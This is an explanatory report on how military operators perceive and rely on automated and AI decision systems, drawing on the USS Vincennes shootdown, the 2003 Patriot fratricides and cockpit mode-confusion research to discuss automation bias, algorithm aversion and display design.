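# What military operators can see and understand of AI in weapons and decision systems

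## What an operator can see of an AI system

Armed forces use software to fly aircraft, sort radar contacts, search imagery and suggest targets. Operators know this software mostly through a display, such as a cockpit panel, a radar console or a map on a command screen. The display shows only a small part of what the software is doing, and what it omits can matter a great deal to someone who has a minute to decide whether to fire. Pilots and air-defence crews faced this problem long before weapons used machine learning.

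An operator uses or supervises a system directly, as a pilot, a radar crew member or an analyst reviewing possible targets does. A tactical commander directs units in an engagement and often sees a system's output only through operators or on a screen shared with them.

"Artificial intelligence" is a loose term. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition under which an AI system generates predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, learns from data, and influences people and environments. The paper argues that the label covers too many military systems for a general criticism of "military AI" to hold. For example, a fault in a target-recommendation tool may not occur in a drone's guidance system. It is therefore useful to ask how each system acquired its behaviour.

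### Programmed automation and learned software

Programmed automation follows rules that engineers wrote. For example, a rule might raise the threat ranking of any contact that descends towards a ship and returns no identification code. An engineer can point to the line of code for each condition.

Learned software gets its behaviour from training. Developers give it thousands of labelled images, for example, or run it through simulated dogfights, and a mathematical procedure adjusts its internal numbers until the outputs score well. Nobody wrote the rule that separates a tank from a truck, and there may be no short rule to find. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* treats this as the main difficulty, because conventional safety methods assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design, and such explanations do not readily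 extend to software that learned its task. The roadmap also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed once training ends, from learning AI, which keeps adapting in service. Learning AI is harder on its users, because the habits they form around its behaviour may become wrong within months as the system changes.

Much of the military software of interest here is decision support, which offers information or recommendations that a person can accept or reject. Wood and colleagues trace it to the 1970s, when it ran on complex decision trees. Developers have since moved from writing rules by hand towards training models on data, and many products now combine the two.

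### Four things a user may know

An operator may know that AI is present, what it is doing, why it is doing it, and when it is likely to fail. They can know any three of these without knowing the fourth.

The presence of AI is the easiest thing for an operator to overlook. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) uses the term "embedded AI" for software that the user does not see separately, such as an algorithm inside a decision aid. The FAA gives an example from civil aviation. The older airliner collision-avoidance system used algorithms that engineers designed around scenarios, while its successor, ACAS X, uses risk models produced by machine learning. An industry speaker in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* thinks pilots do not need to know which system is on board, because they care that it works and alerts them if it fails. That is reasonable up to a point, but it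 assumes the software can detect its own failure. An image classifier that mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher has not malfunctioned in a way that would trigger a warning. A user who knows that a classifier produced the label at least knows to expect that kind of mistake.

When automated flight controls first arrived, airline pilots asked what the automation was doing, why it was doing it, how they had ended up in that situation, and what to expect from it next. Earl Wiener drew this list of questions from cockpit observation. Barshi, Degani and colleagues repeat it in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* and add that pilots still ask such questions in modern cockpits.

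Sometimes an operator can't know when a system is likely to fail because nobody knows. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for testers, lists the unknown performance of black-box software or AI components in untested scenarios as a problem. A display can't show a failure rate that nobody has measured. Even when developers know a system's limits, they still have to tell users about them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, identifies users' misunderstanding of a system's capabilities or limitations as a significant contributor to incidents of harm.

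### Three invented displays

The following examples are invented, and none describes a particular product.

A fighter is flying low at night on autopilot when its nose comes up and it rolls left. The panel shows the pilot altitude, speed, heading and a lit label reading AUTO. While AUTO is lit, separate functions for following the route, avoiding other aircraft and avoiding the ground can all move the controls. The panel does not show which function is acting, which sensor prompted the turn, how old or uncertain that sensor's reading is, or when the manoeuvre will end. A pilot who knows of a nearby turning point will reasonably conclude that the aircraft is following the route a little early, and may push the nose back down to stay under enemy radar. That could be fatal if the ground-avoidance function gave the command, but the pilot would be right to intervene if a faulty altimeter had triggered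 it.

The Boeing 737 MAX's programmed automation had an ambiguity of this sort. As Barshi and colleagues explain, the autopilot, a speed-trim function and a program named MCAS could all drive the motor that tilts the aircraft's horizontal tail. Pulling back on the control column stopped the motor if the autopilot was forcing the nose down, but not if MCAS was, because the design disabled that cut-out while MCAS was active. A pilot who couldn't tell which function was running couldn't predict whether pulling back would stop the motor. The crew of Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in 2018, did not know that MCAS existed.

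In one example, a ship, a patrol aircraft and a headquarters ashore share an air picture. It shows a fused track, a single symbol that combines reports from several sensors or units. The symbol is red, for hostile, with a course, a speed and an altitude beside it. The track combines a four-second-old radar position from the ship with a ninety-second-old report from the patrol aircraft of a radar emission typical of a strike aircraft. Software matched the two because they seemed to come from the same place. The screen does not show how old the reports are, that software matched them, or how doubtful the match was. It also does not show whether the "hostile" label came from a sailor on the ship, a rule about missing identification codes, or a learned classifier.

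One sensor supplied the aircraft's position and another supplied an identity, which may belong to a different aircraft that crossed the first one's path a minute ago. An operator can easily conclude, wrongly, that several sensors agree the aircraft is hostile. The problem is worse if headquarters calls the ship to confirm and the officer there does so by looking at the same red symbol, because both people are then relying on one label. The USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003, after wrong identifications. Both cases involved programmed automation.

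The remaining display is a command screen with a list of recommended targets. The first entry is a warehouse, with a satellite image, coordinates, a score of 0.87 and a suggested aircraft for the strike. The image is eleven hours old, but the user has to open another window to see its time stamp. The score measures how closely the image resembles training pictures of buildings that held rocket launchers. It is not the probability that this building holds one, and it does not reflect who else is inside. The screen does not show which candidates fell below the cut-off, or whether an analyst looked at the picture before the entry reached the list. A commander could easily read 0.87 as "87 per cent sure", and could also assume that someone further down has checked the entry, because on most staffs someone would have.

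On a real system, more than one component may be responsible for a label. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, a data platform in which vision models detect and track objects in images, language models search text for intelligence, and user-defined rules trigger notifications. An alert could appear because a model's detection met a rule that a person wrote. Palantir also offers a plain-English query function for clarifying outputs, so a user who asks why the alert appeared may get an explanation that one learned model generated about another.

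### The pilot, the weapon operator and the commander

A pilot acts within seconds but can observe the aircraft as well as the display. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) drew on simulator studies, surveys and incident reports about programmed airliner automation. They found that crews generally discovered a misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. The aircraft's behaviour gives crews an independent check, though it comes late and sometimes too late.

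A weapon operator at a radar console cannot see the contact, and a wrong identification looks exactly like a right one until after the shot. The operator can check it only against the raw sensor returns, if the console gives access to them, and what others report by radio. The operator benefits most from knowing what an identification is based on and in which conditions such identifications tend to be wrong.

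The tactical commander is further removed from the system than the operator. By the time a label reaches the commander, it may have passed through two or three people, and any doubts the operator had when first accepting it have usually been lost. Yet the commander may know something that neither the software nor the operator does, such as that four friendly aircraft are due back on that bearing. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) treats this as a matter of team awareness, since information is no use to a team if the member who needs it doesn't have it. It recommends displays fitted to each role that also let people check what other roles are seeing and how they interpret it. The report also describes "on-the-loop" work, in which AI runs too fast, or through too much data, for anyone to step in before an error happens. A person can then only switch the system off or change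 its settings. A commander in that position has to learn the system's weak points before the engagement, because there will be no time during it.

These differences limit what any one study can show. An experiment in which pilots understand a cockpit display well is weak evidence that a commander would understand the same software's output shown as a coloured dot.

### Terms for understanding and reliance

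A mental model is a user's working idea of what a system does, why it does it and when it fails. The fighter pilot who believes that AUTO means "following the route" has an incomplete mental model. Barshi and colleagues compare this "user model" with the "machine model", the designers' description of how the system works, to find where the two conflict. Manuals and training shape the user model, which fades with time, fatigue and stress. The FAA worries that if people talk about AI as a copilot, pilots may expect it to fail as a human would, when its malfunctions are notably different.

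Mode awareness is knowing which of its possible behaviours an automated system is following and what it will do next. As Sarter and Woods point out in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, every function designers add gives the human supervisor one more thing to track. A NASA paper, *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, divides failures of mode awareness into mistaking the current mode, not understanding how that mode behaves, and failing to predict what follows. A better label on the panel fixes the first problem but does little for a pilot who reads the label correctly and has forgotten what the mode does.

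Situation awareness covers the world as well as the machine. The National Academies use the engineer Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. A radar operator perceives a contact climbing through 10,000 feet, comprehends that it is an airliner on departure, and projects that it will turn along the airway in two minutes. The fused track in the invented example supports perception well, but the ready-made answer it gives the operator at the comprehension level is doubtful.

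Automation bias means following automated advice, or relying on the absence of an alert, when other available evidence shows that the system is wrong. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This can lead to errors of commission, in which an operator acts on a false alert, and errors of omission, in which an operator misses a problem because no alert came.

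In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested 80 undergraduates on a simple simulated flight task. Half of them had a programmed aid that prompted them about events. The experimenters told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right. On six events the aid stayed silent, and the aided students missed an average of 2.44 of them, against 0.18 in the group without an aid. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times. They did this even though they underrated the aid, guessing that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct when the real figure was 94. Still, the aided group got more events right overall, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68, so removing the aid would have caused more errors than it prevented.

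Professional experience does not seem to give operators much protection against automation errors. Konaev and colleagues report a simulator study of 25 pilots who missed 55 per cent of automation failures, such as wrongly loaded altitude clearances. All 25 shut down an engine after an automated fire warning, although every other engine reading was normal. The shutdowns are slightly weaker evidence than the missed clearances, because an airliner can generally fly on with one engine out and a pilot might shut down a healthy engine as a precaution.

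Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject automated advice that is correct or better than their own judgement. Konaev and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer human forecasts even in tasks where algorithms generally do better, and that after seeing a system make an error, they rate it lower than it deserves. For example, an analyst might get one bad target recommendation in the morning and then ignore twenty good ones in the afternoon.

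Calibrated reliance means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the situation warrants. If a vehicle classifier works well over desert in daylight but poorly over snow, a calibrated user mostly accepts its labels in the desert and checks each one in the snow. The term refers to what users do, which can differ from what they say they believe. Skitka's students would have seemed sceptical of the aid if she had only asked them how accurate they thought it was.

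### How far evidence about older automation carries over

Nearly all of the findings above come from programmed automation, and Konaev and colleagues say the same of research on automation bias in general. There is still a good case for applying them to AI, because users see a system's outputs, not its code. The 737 MAX shows that software can be fully predictable to its designer but unpredictable to the pilot. Woods and Sarter found the risk of surprise greatest when automation acts without an immediate command, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback is weak. None of these conditions depends on how the software was made. The FAA's working rule is to treat problems between people and automation as human-factors problems, not AI problems, unless AI introduces risks that other automation lacks.

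When programmed automation confuses a pilot, an explanation exists, and the pilot can get it from a manual, a mode label or a day in the simulator. Barshi and colleagues propose comparing the user's model with the machine's, which requires a machine model that somebody can write down. A large neural network may have no such model that a person could use.

MCAS and learned classifiers also fail differently. MCAS failed because a sensor gave it false data, and the same false data would trigger it again in the same conditions. A learned classifier can fail on an input that looks ordinary to a human. Konaev and colleagues describe the well-known case of an algorithm that mistook a picture of a turtle for a gun after changes to the pixels that no eye could see. An operator who checks the classifier against the picture can catch a visible mismatch, but cannot see why it happened or predict which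 picture will cause the next one. An enemy also has good reason to make such changes on purpose.

Konaev and colleagues think more sophisticated AI could worsen people's tendency to trust it too much, or could make them wary of software they don't understand. They cite studies in which people became more likely to accept a machine's solution without question as its reasoning became harder to analyze. If that holds for machine-learning systems, opacity will lead to more errors of commission, in which operators act on wrong advice, than refusals. However, the studies they cite mostly used systems simpler than a neural network.

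## Air-defence crews and automated identification, 1988 to 2003

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Aegis, the cruiser's combat system, and Patriot were both programmed automation. They sorted contacts by speeds, heights, ranges and radio codes that people had chosen.

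The *Vincennes* case is much better documented, because Aegis recorded its sensor data and most of the buttons its operators pressed. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared those recordings with the crew's testimony. Fogarty's team could not extract the same data from the ship's large-screen display system, so it could not determine what the captain and his two senior advisers did at their consoles.

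### Seven minutes aboard the *Vincennes*

Iran Air flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civil and military aircraft. The *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats at the time. One of its guns jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. Its radar picked up the airliner 47 nautical miles away, flying at 900 feet. The radar operators could not tell how large the aircraft was. One labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every track that began in Iran.

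Captain Will Rogers, the tactical commander, learned of the contact about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the speedboats. He relied on an air-warfare adviser beside him for the air picture, and the adviser relied on operators talking over a crowded internal voice circuit.

Aircraft carry equipment that answers coded radio queries as part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Any aircraft can answer in Mode III. An answer in Mode II suggests a military aircraft, and the ship's crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14 fighters were using Mode II with the code 1100. The airliner answered in Mode III with the code 6760 from take-off until the missiles hit it. Aegis never associated any other code with the airliner's track.

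About three minutes into the flight, the identification supervisor saw Mode II code 1100 on a separate panel while he had the airliner selected, and he announced a possible F-14. Fogarty's explanation is that the panel picked up replies only from one band of distance, the range gate, which the operator had to move by hand. The supervisor set the gate when the airliner was still over the airfield at Bandar Abbas. He kept the track selected for almost 90 seconds but did not move the gate as the airliner flew towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals much further than usual, so a reply from a military aircraft parked at the airport could have reached the panel. Nobody established which aircraft sent the code.

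The code was probably genuine, but it belonged to a different aircraft, and the equipment did not keep the gate on the selected track. One of the ship's two IFF displays showed codes that software had matched to a track, and the other showed any code received from inside the gate. An operator had to know this difference to see why the second display was weaker evidence.

Within about a minute, the crew were treating the possible F-14 as a definite one. An operator typed the tag "F-14" beside the track on the large screens. The adviser radioed the task force commander, aboard another ship, that an Iranian F-14 was approaching. The commander had no usable real-time data link, so he could not check the claim. He agreed to the engagement and told the *Vincennes* to warn the aircraft first.

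Some people doubted the label. One officer saw the aircraft's altitude rising, jumped up and told Captain Rogers and the adviser that it was "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, two men judged the track to be a routine airline flight. They recalled telling the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the *Sides* also thought the aircraft was no threat, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship.

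Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but held back because the aircraft was not emitting the kind of radar signals an attacking fighter might. The ship sent repeated warnings on two distress frequencies and got no answer. When the aircraft was about ten miles away, Rogers would soon have lost the chance to use his missiles effectively, so he turned the firing key. The missiles struck the airliner at 13,500 feet, 21 seconds after launch.

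### The change of track number

The *Vincennes* first gave the airliner the track number 4474. The *Sides* detected the same aircraft and reported it over the data link as 4131. Aegis matched the two reports correctly, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later a message from the British destroyer HMS *Manchester* used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away.

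Fogarty concluded that no mix-up between tracks had occurred on the data link, because no second aircraft carried the number 4131. That rules out a software error, but a crew member who remembered the airliner's old number could still have called up the wrong aircraft. The recordings show one operator opening track 4474 for five seconds when it belonged to the distant aircraft, which was flying at 448 knots. Two other operators later recalled the airliner's speed as about 445 and 450 knots, although its recorded speed was about 380. The similarity may be a coincidence, and it would not by itself explain why the crew thought the airliner was descending.

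### Why the crew reported a descent

The airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it. Three *Vincennes* operators later gave altitudes that, taken together, describe a descent:

| Range from the ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Altitude an operator recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 |

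The four large screens in front of the captain and his advisers showed a contact's position, course, speed and identity on a flat map, but not its altitude in real time. To get the altitude, someone had to select the track and read a number from a small text display on a console. The display gave only the current altitude, so a user had to remember one reading and compare it with the next to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Rogers did not normally use his text display, because he thought his operators read theirs better than he could.

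The descent reports came mainly from a petty officer, the tactical information coordinator. The figures that reached Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. After that the coordinator called out falling altitudes whenever there was a gap on the circuit, and by the end he was shouting. The console in front of the adviser showed the correct altitude, but he did not look at it. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

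Fogarty suggested that the coordinator, who was calling out range and altitude together, might have read one as the other. Or he might have given only the range, and listeners may have mistaken it for altitude. The reported rate of descent, 1,000 feet per mile, fits this explanation well. An aircraft closing from eleven miles to ten would seem to drop from 11,000 feet to 10,000 if someone mistook its range for its altitude.

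Fogarty also consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is already sure of the story unconsciously bends new information to fit it. The coordinator believed that an F-14 was attacking, so he would have expected it to descend. This explanation is plausible, and it accounts for his repeatedly missing the correct number in front of him. But the specialists arrived after the formal hearing had closed, and Fogarty worded the conclusion cautiously. The explanation is also compatible with a simple misreading, because a man who expected a descent would be slow to notice that he had swapped two numbers.

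Errors of memory then made the record less accurate. One supervisor recalled the airliner at 7,800 feet when the missiles hit, but the recordings show it at that height 33 seconds later, as the wreck fell towards the sea. Other low altitudes in the testimony may have the same origin. The evidence for what the coordinator said is also testimony, because the internal circuits that carried his reports do not appear on the list of circuits the ship was recording.

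The screens may also have misled the officers about the airliner's position. It was flying inside a civil air corridor 20 miles wide, but the adviser's screen showed the corridor as a single line, drawn slightly west of its true centre. Rogers found it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centre line. He might have been suspicious anyway, because in his experience airliners kept to the middle, but a corridor drawn as a band would have shown the aircraft well inside it.

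The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the adviser's last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably had not settled the issue. An aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack, this one had not responded to any warning, and Rogers had less than a minute left. But Fogarty described altitude as one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft has no hostile intent. Rogers had already hesitated once, and a correct reading would at least have given him a reason to hesitate again.

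### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which mainly reports an experiment with West Point cadets, uses the *Vincennes* as an example of algorithm aversion. It says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output under extreme stress. It cites a 2024 paper, also led by Kahn, but the official inquiry does not support this claim.

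Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this was "still a matter for human judgment". An operator entered the airliner's first identity in the system, "unknown assumed enemy", and the crew entered the next, "F-14". Fogarty's report lists a rule by which Aegis could assign the identity "assumed enemy" on its own, but it covered aircraft above 55,000 feet flying at 1,150 knots or more. The airliner was below 14,000 feet, so the rule did not apply.

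Aegis had accurate data consistent with an airliner: a steady climb, a moderate speed, a position inside the airway and a Mode III code. But none of these identified the aircraft. Fogarty called Mode III the least reliable IFF mode, because every aircraft can use it, and Iranian military aircraft had sometimes followed commercial routes in the Gulf. Crowe went further and said that the sensor data did not clearly rule out an F-14.

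One passage in the inquiry comes fairly close to the 2026 account. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis for tactical information. The crew did neglect good data, but the software never advised them that this was an airliner, so they had no such advice to reject. A crew averse to its equipment would also have been slower to believe the Mode II code, the machine reading that began the F-14 label and that the supervisor accepted too readily.

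### Blame, remedies and new displays

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by the crew and no fault in Aegis. He emphasised stress and lack of time, and he held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that one officer had drawn criticism for failing to verify what he told the captain. In a memorandum in the US Department of Defense file, Crist's superiors instructed him to withdraw an administrative censure he had reported.

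The crew's errors also reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe, in his first account, had wrongly described the aircraft as diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The ship's message after the shooting had reported the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending.

Crowe approved the findings on blame but asked for more work on how people used the displays. He and the defence secretary had visited a mock-up of the Aegis control room and thought a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. Crowe wanted the vital data on the large screen, so that officers did not have to keep looking between displays, and he suggested marking contacts as "ascending" or "descending". Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider adding altitude to the large screens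 and find a way to make the IFF range gate follow the selected track. The second change would have dealt directly with the source of the F-14 label.

Fogarty judged the crew adequately trained, although his own evidence suggests a gap in its training. In May 1988 the *Vincennes* had practised against 17 attacking aircraft in busy airspace near the Philippines. The crew told friend from enemy mainly by Mode IV, an encrypted IFF code, which could not distinguish an Iranian airliner from an Iranian fighter. Airliners were common in the Gulf region, with at least 1,775 flights passing through one control centre in a single week, but crews had little experience of challenging them. In the month before the shoot-down, only two of the 150 aircraft that US ships challenged in the Gulf were commercial. Fogarty suggested exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners, use the right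 codes and pass close to simulated enemies.

Training also affected how the crew handled the console. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the adviser's seat, leaving a less experienced man as the ship's own air-warfare coordinator. In the last minute, the console prompted the coordinator to select a weapon. He pressed "ENGAGE" four times, and the prompt came back each time, until he pressed the button for the missile. While waiting for him to finish the authorization, another operator pressed the button to request a guidance radar more than 20 times. This shows that people under this much pressure could fail to take in even a plain instruction on the screen, though none of it caused the misidentification.

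The Navy also funded a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace to the *Vincennes* shootdown and to Iraq's mistaken attack on the frigate USS *Stark* in 1987. Researchers put teams through simulated air-defence scenarios in a laboratory and studied their errors. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, reported that existing displays served even experienced decision-makers poorly in crowded coastal scenarios.

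In *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly describe their aim as applying decision theory and research on human-system interaction to the design of decision aids. Their prototype was built around two ways in which officers reason. An officer using recognition-primed reasoning matches the situation to a familiar pattern and acts on it, while explanation-based reasoning involves building an account of the evidence and looking for what it fails to explain. The *Vincennes* crew relied on recognition when they saw code 1100 and thought of an F-14, and they did very little to test that explanation, for example by asking why an attacking fighter was still climbing. The prototype's six display modules showed users data that had already been combined.

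The baseline tests show that the old displays needed replacing, but not how much the new ones improved decisions. Seven years into the programme, Johnston, Paris and Smith were still planning to test the displays and new training together (*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*). The combined test is relevant to the *Vincennes* because a better screen would have helped the adviser only if he had also learned to look at it before repeating what he heard.

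### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot crews faced a different problem, because the software classified targets for them. On the night of 22 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles as Tornado ZG710 returned to Ali Al Salem air base. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the Patriot crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, heading directly at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. The track had met every criterion for a hostile missile, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

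The Patriot computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. According to a passage of the ministry's report reproduced in the pilots' forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The criteria were therefore very broad, and the Tornado met them when it began descending towards the airfield. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

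The crew queried the aircraft's IFF before firing, as a careful operator should, but getting no reply added very little, because the computer's classification was already based partly on the missing reply. The crew may well have felt that the symbol and the missing reply were two separate pieces of evidence.

FlightGlobal (2004) reported that investigators suspected a power failure in the Tornado's IFF equipment, which had seemed to its crew to be working normally. Scott McCarthy's MIT thesis, which re-examines the accident, still describes this cause as presumed. If it is right, the pilot and the battery were each relying on equipment that gave no warning of its failure.

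The soldiers had less than a minute to decide while they monitored up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal. A press report in the AI Incident Database put the aircraft about 16 miles away, or one minute's flying time, when the missile hit it. FlightGlobal also cites a US Central Command report that the soldiers believed they were firing in self-defence. They were newly trained, and the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, which may have made them more likely to believe the next alarm.

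The soldiers also had little outside help. FlightGlobal reported that the battery was in autonomous mode because of a problem with its communications suite. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was separated from the wider air-defence network, and the crew still made the decision to fire. The Register (2004) quoted a description of the troops as inexperienced, "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions", and without equipment that could have helped them recognize a friendly aircraft. The crew could therefore question the symbol only by reasoning about the aircraft's flight path, and they had less than a minute to do it.

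False classifications were a known problem during the war. The Register's article, in the copy held by the AI Incident Database, describes Patriot screens that showed friendly aircraft as incoming ballistic missiles. The system did not always correct the label. A witness named Riggs recalled that everyone in a command post was staring at the screens when a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting at them not to shoot. The technician evidently knew something about the tracks that the display did not show the soldiers. On 2 April, less than two weeks after the Tornado was lost, two Patriot missiles brought down an F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*, instantly killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

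Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister, told Parliament that the immediate cause of the Tornado incident was that the battery, following its self-defence rules, misidentified the aircraft and engaged it, but that no single cause was to blame. He listed the Tornado's IFF failure and the wide classification criteria among the contributory factors. FlightGlobal's account of the ministry's report adds the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training. The Register summarised the British finding more narrowly as a "system error".

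The Royal Air Force planned to fit new IFF equipment to all its Tornados of this type. That would make a Tornado less likely to fail to reply to an IFF signal, but the Patriot's computer would still treat a missing reply as a sign of a missile. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could meet the Patriot's criteria for a missile. Tightening those criteria would address the cause more directly, but it would also make the system more likely to miss a real missile with an unusual flight path.

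Investigators also had trouble reading the data. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* says the British inquiry took twelve months, partly because it was difficult to get American technical data in a format that worked with British systems. The US Navy laboratory that received the *Vincennes* tapes had produced its first results in two days.

### Opposite errors

The *Vincennes* crew had accurate measurements showing that the aircraft was climbing, but acted on a belief that contradicted them. The Patriot crew accepted an incorrect classification from its system. Flight 655 might have survived if the *Vincennes* officers had paid more attention to their system, and the Tornado might have survived if the Patriot crew had doubted its own. A general order to trust the machine, or to distrust it, would therefore have helped only one of the crews.

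This contrast is slightly overstated, because the *Vincennes* error also began with misplaced trust in a display. Both crews took a reading as evidence about a particular aircraft without knowing enough about what had produced the reading. The supervisor on the *Vincennes* needed to know that the Mode II reply had come from the same distance as the airport. The Patriot crew needed to know how many kinds of friendly aircraft could produce the same missile symbol. In principle, somebody could have worked this out before the war by comparing the written criteria with the way Tornados normally came in to land, but the soldiers could not do so from a symbol in under a minute.

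The two crews also needed different help from other people. The *Vincennes* had many people who could have corrected the error, including an officer in the same room who suspected the aircraft was an airliner, but the captain got his information through one trusted adviser who did not check it. The Patriot crew had too little information from outside the battery. Connecting a battery to the network gives its crew more evidence, though a networked Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, still shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in 2024.

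Fogarty's proposal to fly drones like airliners for training could be adapted for Patriot crews. In their exercises, the system would label a friendly aircraft as a missile, and the right decision would be to hold fire. Soldiers who learn to wait may wait too long when a real anti-radiation missile approaches, but a crew that has seen only correct labels has no way to learn what a false one looks like.

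## Flight automation that acts on its own, from mode confusion to automatic ground avoidance

An air-defence crew can stop a wrong label from causing harm by holding its fire, but pilots may not get that chance, because flight automation can move the aircraft before they understand what it is doing. Airliner autopilots, the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS and the F-16's ground-avoidance system are all programmed automation that can do this.

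### How pilots lose track of an autopilot

An airliner's flight management system can fly a programmed route from take-off to landing. Pilots give it targets, such as an altitude or a speed, and select a mode, which determines how the aircraft reaches them. A pilot may have five or more ways to change altitude. The system can also change mode without a command, for example to keep the speed safe when a pilot selects too steep a climb.

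Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how a mode change contributed to the 1990 crash of an airliner at Bangalore. The aircraft had come within 200 feet of the altitude the pilot had last entered, so the automation had begun levelling off. The pilot then selected a lower altitude. Normally the mode would have changed only if the pilot also pulled a knob, but during levelling off the new altitude alone switched the aircraft into a mode called OPEN DESCENT, which set the engines to idle. The aircraft descended steeply to keep up its speed, and the automation did not apply any altitude limits in its program. Sarter and Woods think the pilot did not realise that the aircraft was levelling off, and so had no reason to check the display for a new mode. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to prevent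 the crash.

Sarter and Woods also tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. Each pilot flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as both co-pilot and air traffic control. The researchers planned events to expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge, and in quiet moments they asked about situations that didn't fit into the simulation.

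They asked each pilot how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots. The answer depends on the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers and changes mode as the aircraft gathers speed:

- **ARM:** the pilot moves the levers part of the way forward and presses a take-off button.
- **N1:** the autothrottle pushes the levers to take-off power. If the pilot pulls them back, it pushes them forward again.
- **THR HOLD, from 64 knots:** the autothrottle leaves the levers where they are, and the pilot can move them.

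At 40 knots the autothrottle is still in N1 mode, so a pilot who wants to stop has to disconnect it and pull the levers back. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the disconnection. When asked whether they would disconnect the autothrottle, three of the 16 realised their mistake. Two others were unsure and suggested holding the levers back by hand. The other four pilots disconnected it immediately, although one did so only because he thought it was standard procedure. These were mostly spoken answers, so they may exaggerate the danger. In a real take-off, a pilot with a hand on the levers would feel them move, but would then have to work out the reason while the aircraft was still accelerating.

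The researchers also switched off the simulated radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The aircraft kept descending at the same rate. The guidance symbols vanished from the main attitude display, and a warning flag appeared only on a standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the main display; the researchers did not time them precisely. They concluded that removing a symbol is probably a poor way to show that something has gone wrong.

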